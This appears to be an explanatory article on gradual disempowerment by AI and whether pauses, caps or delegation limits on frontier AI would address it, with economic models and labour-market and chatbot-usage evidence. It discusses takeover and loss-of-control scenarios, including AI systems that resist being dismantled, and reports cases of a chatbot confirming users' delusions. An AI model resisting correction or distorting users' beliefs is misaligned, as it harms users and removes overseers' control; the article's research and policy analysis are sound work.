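# Gradual disempowerment as a reason to halt frontier AI development

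## What is gradual disempowerment, and what could a halt mean?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over societal systems as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, until people can no longer reverse the loss. Societal systems are large structures, such as the economy, culture and the state, that people both shape and depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. That July, the same six authors published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

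In gradual disempowerment, people lose control to AI without any system needing to seize it. Companies, governments and individuals give AI one role after another wherever it does the work better or more cheaply. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead describes a sudden takeover, in which a very capable system, or several acting together, outmanoeuvres people and seizes control.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that societal systems currently serve people fairly well, for two reasons. One is explicit control, in which people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, thought and cooperation. They suggest that the importance of implicit alignment is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

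If AI does the work, that dependence ends, and companies and states face less pressure to keep people healthy and content. Explicit control also weakens, since workers achieve little by striking if their employer no longer needs them. The systems also affect one another. Money buys political influence, for instance, so people who have lost economic power may find it harder to use the state to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They consider this an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but lose their share of influence, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even basic needs.

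This can happen without any AI system misbehaving. A model that does exactly what a bank wants still replaces the bank's loan officer, so the authors say that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". They offer some proposals for slowing the process, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

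Gradual disempowerment also differs from one person relying too heavily on a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, calls that problem situational disempowerment. For example, an exchange may leave the user with a distorted picture of reality or a value judgment that is not authentically their own. The study treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural, but describes a possible link between the two. If teams of people and AI systems produce work with skewed values and still outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from what people want.

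Earlier writers had described parts of the idea. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the 2019 post *What failure looks like* of a world "going out with a whimper", in which machines' pursuit of easily measured goals, such as profit or lower reported crime, slowly crowds out human reasoning. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, described a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another until people can no longer stop them. One step in that story is a failure to agree on when and how much to slow down. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted an "accumulative" hypothesis with the usual "decisive" one. On the accumulative view, smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument does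 not depend on a trigger or a collapse.

### From training a model to handing it decisions

Whether a halt would help depends on when in an AI system's life people lose influence. A bank that lends to small businesses can illustrate this.

A developer first trains a model, which does not yet change anything at the bank. Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, and produces a very large set of numbers called weights. If the model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time, it is a frontier model.

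The developer then releases the model, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer can later withdraw access that it sells, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The bank itself deploys the model. It connects the model to its records and has it read applicants' accounts and draft a credit assessment, while a loan officer still makes the decision.

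Delegation begins when the bank treats the model's answer as the final decision. The bank might start with small loans, then raise the loan limit, then let the model rewrite the lending criteria, and at some point dismiss the officers who used to do the job. The boundary between deployment and delegation is blurred in practice, because an officer who signs every draft without reading it has in effect delegated the decision.

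People lose influence, in the sense that matters here, mostly by delegating decisions to AI. A shopkeeper could once plead a case to a bank's loan officer, and the officers could together refuse to carry out a policy they thought would ruin the town. Both kinds of influence existed because the bank needed its officers. Deploying a model already reduces this influence somewhat if it lets one officer do the work of five, but the bank still depends on its people as long as they make its decisions.

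Delegation can also become hard to undo. A single bank could presumably hire loan officers again. But if every bank has done the same, along with its suppliers and its regulator, there may be few trained officers left and nobody in a position to insist on hiring them. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to a hundred billion AI employees. They would then have no other way to get it done, and the system they had built could stop them from dismantling it, so that eventually "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". The point of no return is the stage after which people could not regain lost influence even if they agreed to try.

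A handful of companies train frontier models, but each bank, hospital and ministry decides separately what to delegate to them, often long after a model's release. At any given time, then, existing models could competitively do some work that organisations have not yet given them. Delegation also affects training, because the fees organisations pay to use today's models help finance the next ones.

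As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, carrying out long series of actions alone or in teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI.

### What each policy would stop

People use the words "pause" and "halt" for policies that act on quite different parts of this chain, and much confusion follows from it.

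The mildest is a short training pause, in which developers stop training more capable models for a limited time to allow time for other measures. In September 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the "temporary pace changes" at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were a good first step. Adler wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, with companies using the extra time to work on serious preventative controls. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has suggested a broader version, a global mechanism to slow or even pause development so that society could catch up, but gave few specifics.

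An indefinite cap on capability forbids training beyond some level and sets no end date. It differs from a pause in duration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. It distinguishes a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium of years or longer. Barnett and Scher see the pause as the period in which governments would build the machinery for the moratorium.

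A cap on capability is hard to specify because nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet. A regulator would probably have to cap something else, and the obvious candidate is computing power. Barnett and Scher point out that advanced training needs many chips, and that large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count. They also warn that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Capability could then gradually rise under a fixed cap on computing power. Developers also keep improving a model after its main training run, in what they call post-training, and a rule that covered only the main run would not limit those improvements.

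The short pause and the indefinite cap are both training halts. They stop the training of models more capable than those that exist, but leave existing models in use.

A comprehensive halt also restricts the release or running of advanced models. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, which might last for decades. Whether it would apply to the bank depends on which systems the authorities chose to restrict. Barnett and Scher direct their halt at dangerous AI activities, so it could well exclude a lending model some way behind the frontier. Even a halt that covers deployment can therefore allow most ordinary replacement of people to continue.

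Ending the production of advanced chips is another way to bring about a comprehensive halt, since both training and running a model need hardware. It would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running, and a bank whose supplier had enough of them would notice little at first. Over time, the policy would limit how many copies of a model the world could run at once, which matters if the worry is the amount of work that AI takes over. The present supply chain is concentrated, which makes such a measure conceivable, but Barnett and Scher caution that countries could eventually set up their own chip production.

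Other rules would restrict how AI systems are used, not how they are trained. A deployment limit restricts who may use an AI system, where, or at what scale. It might keep AI out of lending altogether, or allow a bank to use it for no more than a fifth of its loan applications. A delegation limit restricts which decisions, assets or powers anyone may hand to an AI system, however capable it is. It might require a named person to decide every loan, or bar an AI system from controlling the bank's capital. The bank could still use the most capable model available to analyse applications under a delegation limit, whereas a strict deployment limit could stop it from using even a weak model that only drafts letters.

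| Policy | Where it acts | What the bank could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Short training pause | Training, for a limited time | Delegate to any existing model, and expect better ones later |
| Indefinite cap on capability | Training, with no end date | Delegate to any existing model, but to none above the cap |
| Comprehensive halt | Training, and the release or running of advanced models | Delegate to models that fall below the line |
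| End to advanced chip production | Hardware for training and running | Delegate to existing models while suppliers have chips |
| Deployment limit | Deployment | Use AI only where, and as much as, the rule allows |
| Delegation limit | Delegation | Use any model for analysis, while people keep the protected decisions |

The danger of gradual disempowerment may not by itself imply a halt, since a danger can be real and grave and still call for another remedy. Barnett and Scher base their case for a halt on different risks: loss of control to misaligned AI, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. Even if their argument succeeds on those grounds, it does not automatically apply to a world in which every AI system behaves as its owner intends.

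The other question is whether a halt would affect the process at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that accounts such as those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If the danger depends on that progress, a training halt would remove one of its causes. But if the models already released are good enough to take over most of the roles in question, the bank could keep replacing its loan officers for years after the last training run.

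## How would people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state?

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, in this order:

1. Societal systems serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: explicit control and implicit alignment.
3. If AI makes the systems less dependent on people, both grow weaker, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
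4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, and especially if they drift together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument is that people would lose influence because the economy, culture and the state would depend on them less. The claim about bad incentives is different, because it could hold even if AI replaced nobody. A lender that profits when borrowers misread the terms already has a reason to write confusing contracts, and it could use AI to find the wording that confuses borrowers most. Critics doubt several steps in the argument, and how much influence people have lost so far is a separate empirical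 question.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for work has made up about 60% for over a century. These shares overlap because the first measures spending and the second measures income. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Somebody in a city can buy coffee without anyone having to intend that result, because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and other people pay for the buyer's own work.

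People also steer the economy by refusing to work in industries they dislike. An industry with a bad reputation may have trouble hiring talented people today, but it would have no such trouble with AI.

Earlier machines left most of people's influence intact because each took over a narrow task and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person decides which calculations are worth doing. AI can increasingly make that decision too, which leaves people fewer tasks to move on to. Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives that would drive companies to replace people with AI.

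Competitive pressure is one way people could lose influence. A company that has people check every purchase and investment will act more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, and may eventually go out of business. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued that competition can force organisations to delegate even to AI they do not trust. If a system is skilled enough, a bank may lose more by not using it than from its mistakes, particularly if other people bear part of the cost. A common reply is that customers prefer trustworthy AI, so the market will supply it. Krueger accepts that this would work if making AI trustworthy cost nothing, but thinks developers cannot currently do it however much they spend. Even a system that did exactly what its owner wanted could still harm other people.

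AI is also easy to copy. A bank needs years to train each loan officer, but once a model can do the job, running another copy takes only computing power, and the copies do not tire.

Regulation also favors replacing workers with AI. Companies that employ people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while few equivalent rules or costs apply to AI systems. Some of the savings from automation therefore come from how governments tax and regulate employment, and companies would get them even if the AI did the job no better than a person.

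The last incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before AI can do the work. If a bank expects a model to be assessing loans in five years, it has little reason to train new loan officers now, and students have little reason to choose the career. By the time the model arrives, the bank may have few competent people left to compare it with. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a similar problem in software development, where AI-generated code still depends heavily on human judgment and maintenance. Companies save money immediately by cutting junior positions, but people need those positions to become senior engineers.

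### What happens to demand when wages stop

Companies that replace their workers also lose customers, and they can see that people without wages buy less. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that this is too weak a deterrent.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so a company saves 70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 35 in sales. But in an industry of ten equal companies, the one that automated bears only a tenth of that loss, or 3.5. It gains 66.5, while the ten companies together gain 35.

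The model also assumes that each further task is harder to automate than the last. Each company automates a share (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *d* is the lost demand, *N* is the number of companies and *k* is how quickly the difficulty rises. Their joint profits would be highest if each automated a share (*s* − *d*)/*k*. With the numbers above and a very large number of companies, they automate twice that share. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of demand, so it would automate only the share that maximises profits overall. Each company does best by automating too much regardless of what its rivals do, so neither foresight nor a voluntary agreement would help.

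In this model, the gap grows if AI also produces more per task. Each company automates further to win customers from its rivals, but because they all do it, nobody's share grows. Spending by owners helps only partly. On the same numbers, owners would have to spend half of everything they saved on the industry's own products to make up for the workers' lost spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model one industry at one moment, with identical companies, and they say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to detect. They also measure demand in money, but if AI makes products cheaper, people may consume more even as the industry's revenue falls. The model gives good reason to think that competition can push automation beyond what even the owners would choose, but it does not show that people would end up poor.

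Workers' savings also help fund automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation stops needing them. Companies that automate too quickly can reduce wages, and therefore savings, so much that they undermine the funding for further automation. Edhan and Hellman use "automation breakaway" for the point at which income from machines and AI can finance automation by itself. Investors depend on people with jobs only until that point. This dependence is a form of implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss. The paper gives conditions for breakaway but no date. It also leaves open what happens to workers, since more AI raises total labour income if AI is a poor substitute for people and lowers it if AI is a good one.

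In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the far end of the process, assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, and that computing power grows without limit. In this model, the economy automates everything it needs to keep growing, such as energy, logistics and science. People may keep some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. Wages stay above zero because a person's work still saves computing power that has other uses, and on average they are higher than before such AI existed. But they cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, so they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of GDP tends to zero.

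Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that all present computers together perform about 10^21, and that computers in the distant future could perform up to 10^54. Taken literally, these figures mean that the world's eight billion brains still have at least tens of thousands of times the computing power of its computers. Labour's share would then reach zero only if hardware expanded enormously or AI could do human work with much less computing power than a brain uses.

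Restrepo's economy illustrates relative disempowerment. People are richer than before, through wages, shares or government payments, but their purchases direct a shrinking share of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure for purposes that no person cares about, and GDP would still look strong throughout.

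David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that owning AI may not protect people. He pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud admitted that this was one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story, and that people might well go on collecting some small rent forever.

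Economic disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need. Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, perhaps a long one, in which goods and services are cheap and people face no further economic pressure. The danger comes once the machine economy has doubled enough times to make something basic, such as land or energy, scarce. An acre that feeds one family could then support much profitable computing, and its price would rise accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure behind human necessities once people make up a small part of the market. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment remained abundant.

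*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a related danger, in which unverified AI activity takes resources away from human consumption while the economy appears to boom. In the model, this collapse happens only if society allows itself to gradually lose the ability to check what AI does. Otherwise, AI produces enough to cover its own running costs and a large rise in consumption.

### Culture

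The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits, values and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed people to carry it, so useful ones, such as recipes, crafts, money and ways of settling disputes, have often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. Harmful variants have also spread, but their dependence on people limited the damage, since a belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others.

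Natural selection among cultures removes harmful ones only when the communities that hold them fail, so it has always protected individuals poorly, and many people have suffered under ideologies as a result. People have also shaped culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and the promotion of certain values. But culture shapes what people want, so it is harder to tell whether culture serves them than whether the economy does.

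Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread without removing people from the process. AI can take part at every stage. It can write a story, choose who sees it, discuss it with readers, and be a reader itself. Many people will also find it appealing, because AI companions can offer tutoring or therapy at any hour and something like unlimited patience and affection, which few people get from others. Once enough conversation passes through AI, people who avoid it are at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

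One result is that material AI systems can easily process and pass on gains an advantage, whether or not it does people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both the posts and the articles entered the data companies used to train later models. With a few lines of text, users could later get a different company's model to behave like Sydney. This is a single case and the harm was small, but Sydney's persistence didn't depend on people liking it.

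AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test versions of a headline or video to see which one holds attention. AI could search far more widely for content that exploits human weaknesses, including more persuasive conspiracy theories and more extreme political ideas. Societies have learned to cope with spam and propaganda slowly, through experience, and AI could produce new forms faster than they can adapt.

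Much of this loss of influence can begin while people still do the work. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. A songwriter who accepts most of a model's suggestions still has the job, but the model influences what people sing.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America. By their account, modern tools have helped many of these peoples make elaborate traditional art and share it widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could similarly become more productive than ever but have little influence on what most of the world's cultural activity is about.

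Absolute disempowerment would remove the old limit on harm, because an ideology that destroyed its human followers could survive if AI systems kept it going. People might become a resource in cultural conflicts they did not understand, or lose their judgment to entertainment much more compelling than today's social media. This part of the argument is more speculative than the economic one. Kulveit and colleagues offer no measurements to support it, and it requires AI systems that sustain a culture largely by themselves, which is far more than a chatbot with a recognisable personality can do.

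### The state

Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, work in the administration and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, see this need as a major reason states came to educate people and give them political rights. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Citizens control the state most visibly through elections, but its dependence on them also gives it reasons to look after them between elections.

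Taxes are one tie between a government and its people. A government that gets most of its revenue from people's work benefits when they are healthy, skilled and productive. If most of that revenue came from AI profits instead, the government would have less to gain from schools and hospitals, and less to lose by ignoring the people who use them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison is useful because it concerns real countries, but it is imperfect. Many political scientists have found that oil helps authoritarian governments last, while others dispute that this is a general rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests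 that existing institutions matter a great deal.

A state may also find AI profits much harder to collect than oil profits. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax, and explains that its high initial costs favour state ownership. Private companies, often foreign ones, own the leading AI systems. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the United Kingdom and finds that ordinary corporate tax would bring in almost nothing from AI. Businesses would deduct the licence fees they paid to the technology's owners, and competition would remove most of the remaining profit. Only a levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the money as it left the country, would reach the surplus. A government without such a tax could lose its income from workers, gain little in return and end up poor, unlike the classic rentier state.

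The comparison understates the danger in another respect. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and they can refuse orders. The need to recruit security forces from the population also limits how badly a government can mistreat it. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. They could also let a government detect and stop a protest before it became large enough to matter.

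Duvenaud argues that even a democratic government might use such powers. In his view, states can tolerate civil disobedience when most people have jobs to go to, but a state that allowed today's forms of agitation might collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had unlimited free time and AI assistance. The state would also lose less by restricting people's movement, because it would no longer need them to get to work.

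People also influence the state through the law, though less visibly. They write statutes, interpret them and decide when to enforce them, and many officials use their discretion to prevent absurd or cruel results. AI can already draft and analyse legal documents. If it also drafted most legislation and decided most cases, the law could become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand their own obligations.

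Governments have strong reasons to hand more of their work to AI. They fear falling behind other states, AI could make administration cheaper, and an AI official, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes or build a personal following. Duvenaud expects politicians to gradually become conduits for AI advice. In the short run, this might make them better at representing voters.

Relative disempowerment of citizens would look roughly like a state with low crime, efficient services and regular elections, where systems that neither voters nor ministers can follow make the real decisions. Disempowerment would become absolute if the state pursued its own survival without regard to its people and treated them as a problem to manage. Citizens could then lose their basic freedoms, and the officials who might once have objected would be gone.

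### How the systems weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one system correct another, such as government regulation of companies and the restraint of governments by public opinion, can also work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Today, companies that have invested heavily in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites. The incentives to adopt AI also apply to companies, governments and individuals at the same time, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others.

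Even successful corrections can create a new problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing the companies and paying everyone an income. This repairs some of the economic damage, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. Economic influence has shifted from citizens to the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The economy still serves people, but only for as long as the state does, and AI is weakening the state's reasons to serve them.

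Such payments would not slow the replacement of workers either. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income raises living standards but does not change each company's incentive to automate. Duvenaud also sees a political problem. When people create their own wealth, one person's success need not harm another, but people who live on a fixed public budget compete for shares of it. The government then has to judge whose way of life deserves support. He concedes that citizens could also unite to demand a larger budget for everyone.

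Protecting people's influence in one area can weaken it in another. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they may say and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government helps only if their opinions remain their own, so it makes the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on culture.

Redistribution can still help, because a state that people still control can support them for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. People who depend on AI may still be able to challenge its decisions and change the arrangements under which it operates. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Mutual reinforcement matters mainly because it can remove those means. A society that has lost control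 of its economy can use the state to regain it, unless it has been losing control of the state as well.

### What each mechanism depends on

A training halt leaves existing models in use, so its effect on each mechanism depends on how capable the AI behind that mechanism needs to be. The entries below are inferences from how the mechanisms work and from what AI can do as of December 2026. None of the works discussed above classifies the mechanisms this way. "Both" means that wider use of today's AI could start the mechanism, but more capable AI would be needed for it to go as far as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

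| Mechanism | What it needs | Reasoning (analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure to replace people | Both | Existing models already do some work more cheaply, so rivals feel the pressure now. Better models would extend it to more roles. |
| Delegation to AI that nobody fully trusts | Both | The gain only has to exceed the cost of errors to the organisation itself. That is plausible today for small loans, and less so for running the whole bank. |
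| Ease of copying | Wider use of today's AI | Companies can already copy any trained model. Hardware sets the limit. |
| Lighter rules for AI than for workers | Wider use of today's AI | The difference in rules exists now and favours any system that can replace a worker. |
| Anticipatory disinvestment in skills | Both | Today's AI can take over junior tasks, but much of the effect comes from expecting better AI, even if it never arrives. |
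| Falling demand as wages stop | Both | The effect requires only cheap AI and workers who do not recover their income. Displacement large enough to shrink the whole economy's demand probably requires AI that can also do much physical work. |
| Labour's share of income falling to near zero | More capable AI | Restrepo assumes AI that can do all valuable work, and far more computing power. Today's models cannot replace most manual workers. |
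| Competition with AI for land and energy | More capable AI | Data centres already use both, but pricing people out of necessities would take a machine economy many times larger than today's and able to run mostly without people. |
| AI making and selecting culture for people | Wider use of today's AI | Current models can write, compose, recommend and converse well enough to compete for attention. |
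| Harmful culture surviving without people | More capable AI | AI systems would have to sustain both the culture and themselves with little human help. |
| Loss of the tax tie | Both | Replacing office workers would reduce income tax. Making citizens unimportant to public finance would require AI to produce most of the economy's output. |
| Loss of the security tie | Both | Current AI can analyse surveillance data on a large scale. Replacing most soldiers and police officers would require much better robots. |
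| Loss of human discretion in law and administration | Wider use of today's AI | Much of this work consists of reading, drafting and applying rules to files. What holds it back is mainly the decision to delegate. |
| Mutual reinforcement and shifted burdens | Both | Money already buys political influence, and some people already live on state support. The effect becomes hard to reverse only once several other mechanisms are well advanced. |

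## How much influence have people already lost to AI?

Several of these mechanisms need only wider use of today's AI, so some loss of influence could already be visible. It is hard to detect because it is easily confused with using AI or delegating to it. Even if a bank lets a model decide every loan, people have lost influence only if the officers, customers or regulators who could once change the bank's lending can no longer do so when they try. Most available figures measure use, and a few measure delegation.

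### The indicators proposed in 2025

Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators for the economy, culture and the state. They warned that there is often no external standard for judging whether these systems serve people. They also left open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. The table lists their main indicators, and its second and third columns are analysis.

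| Proposed indicator | What it would measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Income from work, a rough proxy for economic influence | The share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | The size of AI activity | A large AI sector could still produce what people want |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Delegation | Directors may still be able to reverse the decisions |
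| AI spending that no person supervises | Delegation | The spending may stay within limits that people set and can change |
| Human share of widely consumed culture | Who makes culture | A human author may simply accept a model's suggestions |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Use, and perhaps dependence | A close relationship need not change what someone believes or does |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Use or delegation, depending on who decides | An official may sign every draft without reading it |
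| Complexity of legislation | How hard the law is to understand | Laws were growing more complex long before AI |
| Effectiveness of voting and other democratic mechanisms | Influence | Money and party politics also affect it |

Only the last of these is a direct measure of influence, and it is probably the hardest to calculate. Some of the others are simple in principle, but the data do not exist in a usable form. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, so they group an AI developer's profits with a landlord's as capital income. Companies generally do not have to disclose which decisions they leave to AI.

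AI's share of the cultural works produced can differ greatly from its share of what people consume. The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of its daily uploads but only about 0.5% of streams. Counting uploads would have greatly exaggerated how much AI music people heard. The indicator that Kulveit and colleagues proposed avoids this error because it covers only widely consumed work.

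They also suggested testing how well models can influence people's emotions, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. Such tests would measure how AI could change culture, and could give some warning before it did. They proposed studying AI's part in activities that turn economic power into political power, such as lobbying, to see whether losses in one system spread to another.

### Jobs and the labour share

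Labour's share of income has fallen in the United States, but much of the fall came before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure covers only businesses outside farming, so it is narrower than the share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues use. It fell from more than 60% around 2000 to below 60% in the early 2010s, and by the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have contributed to the latest decline, but the measure cannot separate its effect from those of trade, market concentration or the business cycle.

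Employment data can show more, because researchers can compare jobs that AI is likely to affect with jobs that it is not. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They use records from ADP, a large payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divide them into five groups.

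The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in it grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 compared with 110, if both started at 100). The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

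Young people's employment has fallen mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them, with little change in how many leave. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mainly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This pattern is consistent with anticipatory disinvestment, since firms would stop hiring beginners before they dismissed anyone. It is also consistent with AI having simply taken over beginners' tasks, and the payroll records do not include employers' reasons.

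Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample also overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that survived, because it follows the same firms throughout.

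Another possible cause is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which made many firms cut hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), the same economists argue that interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August update strengthens that argument, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. AI plausibly caused at least part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

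Other researchers have found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of occupations in the US was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

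In 2026 two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, published a similar analysis in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people.

These results conflict less than they seem. The Danish data end in 2024 and mostly describe people who already had jobs, while the Stanford gap comes from people firms did not hire. An average across all ages can also hide a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties.

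All of these studies measure employment or pay, which are not the same as influence, though workers who are easy to replace have less power to bargain or strike. So far, employers in the ADP data have adjusted the number of jobs and have not changed base pay in the same way. If workers in exposed occupations had lost much bargaining power, their pay might eventually fall behind too. The hiring gap also matters because fewer beginners now means fewer experienced people later who could take a decision back from AI.

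### Conversations and companions

The largest study of how AI affects individual users is *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

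The stronger model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe in three categories:

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, the model confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user lets the model decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, the user does this systematically.
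- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In a severe case, this happens across many areas of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. The other two categories each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

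Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential in one of the categories, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In some of the personal conversations, the model wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

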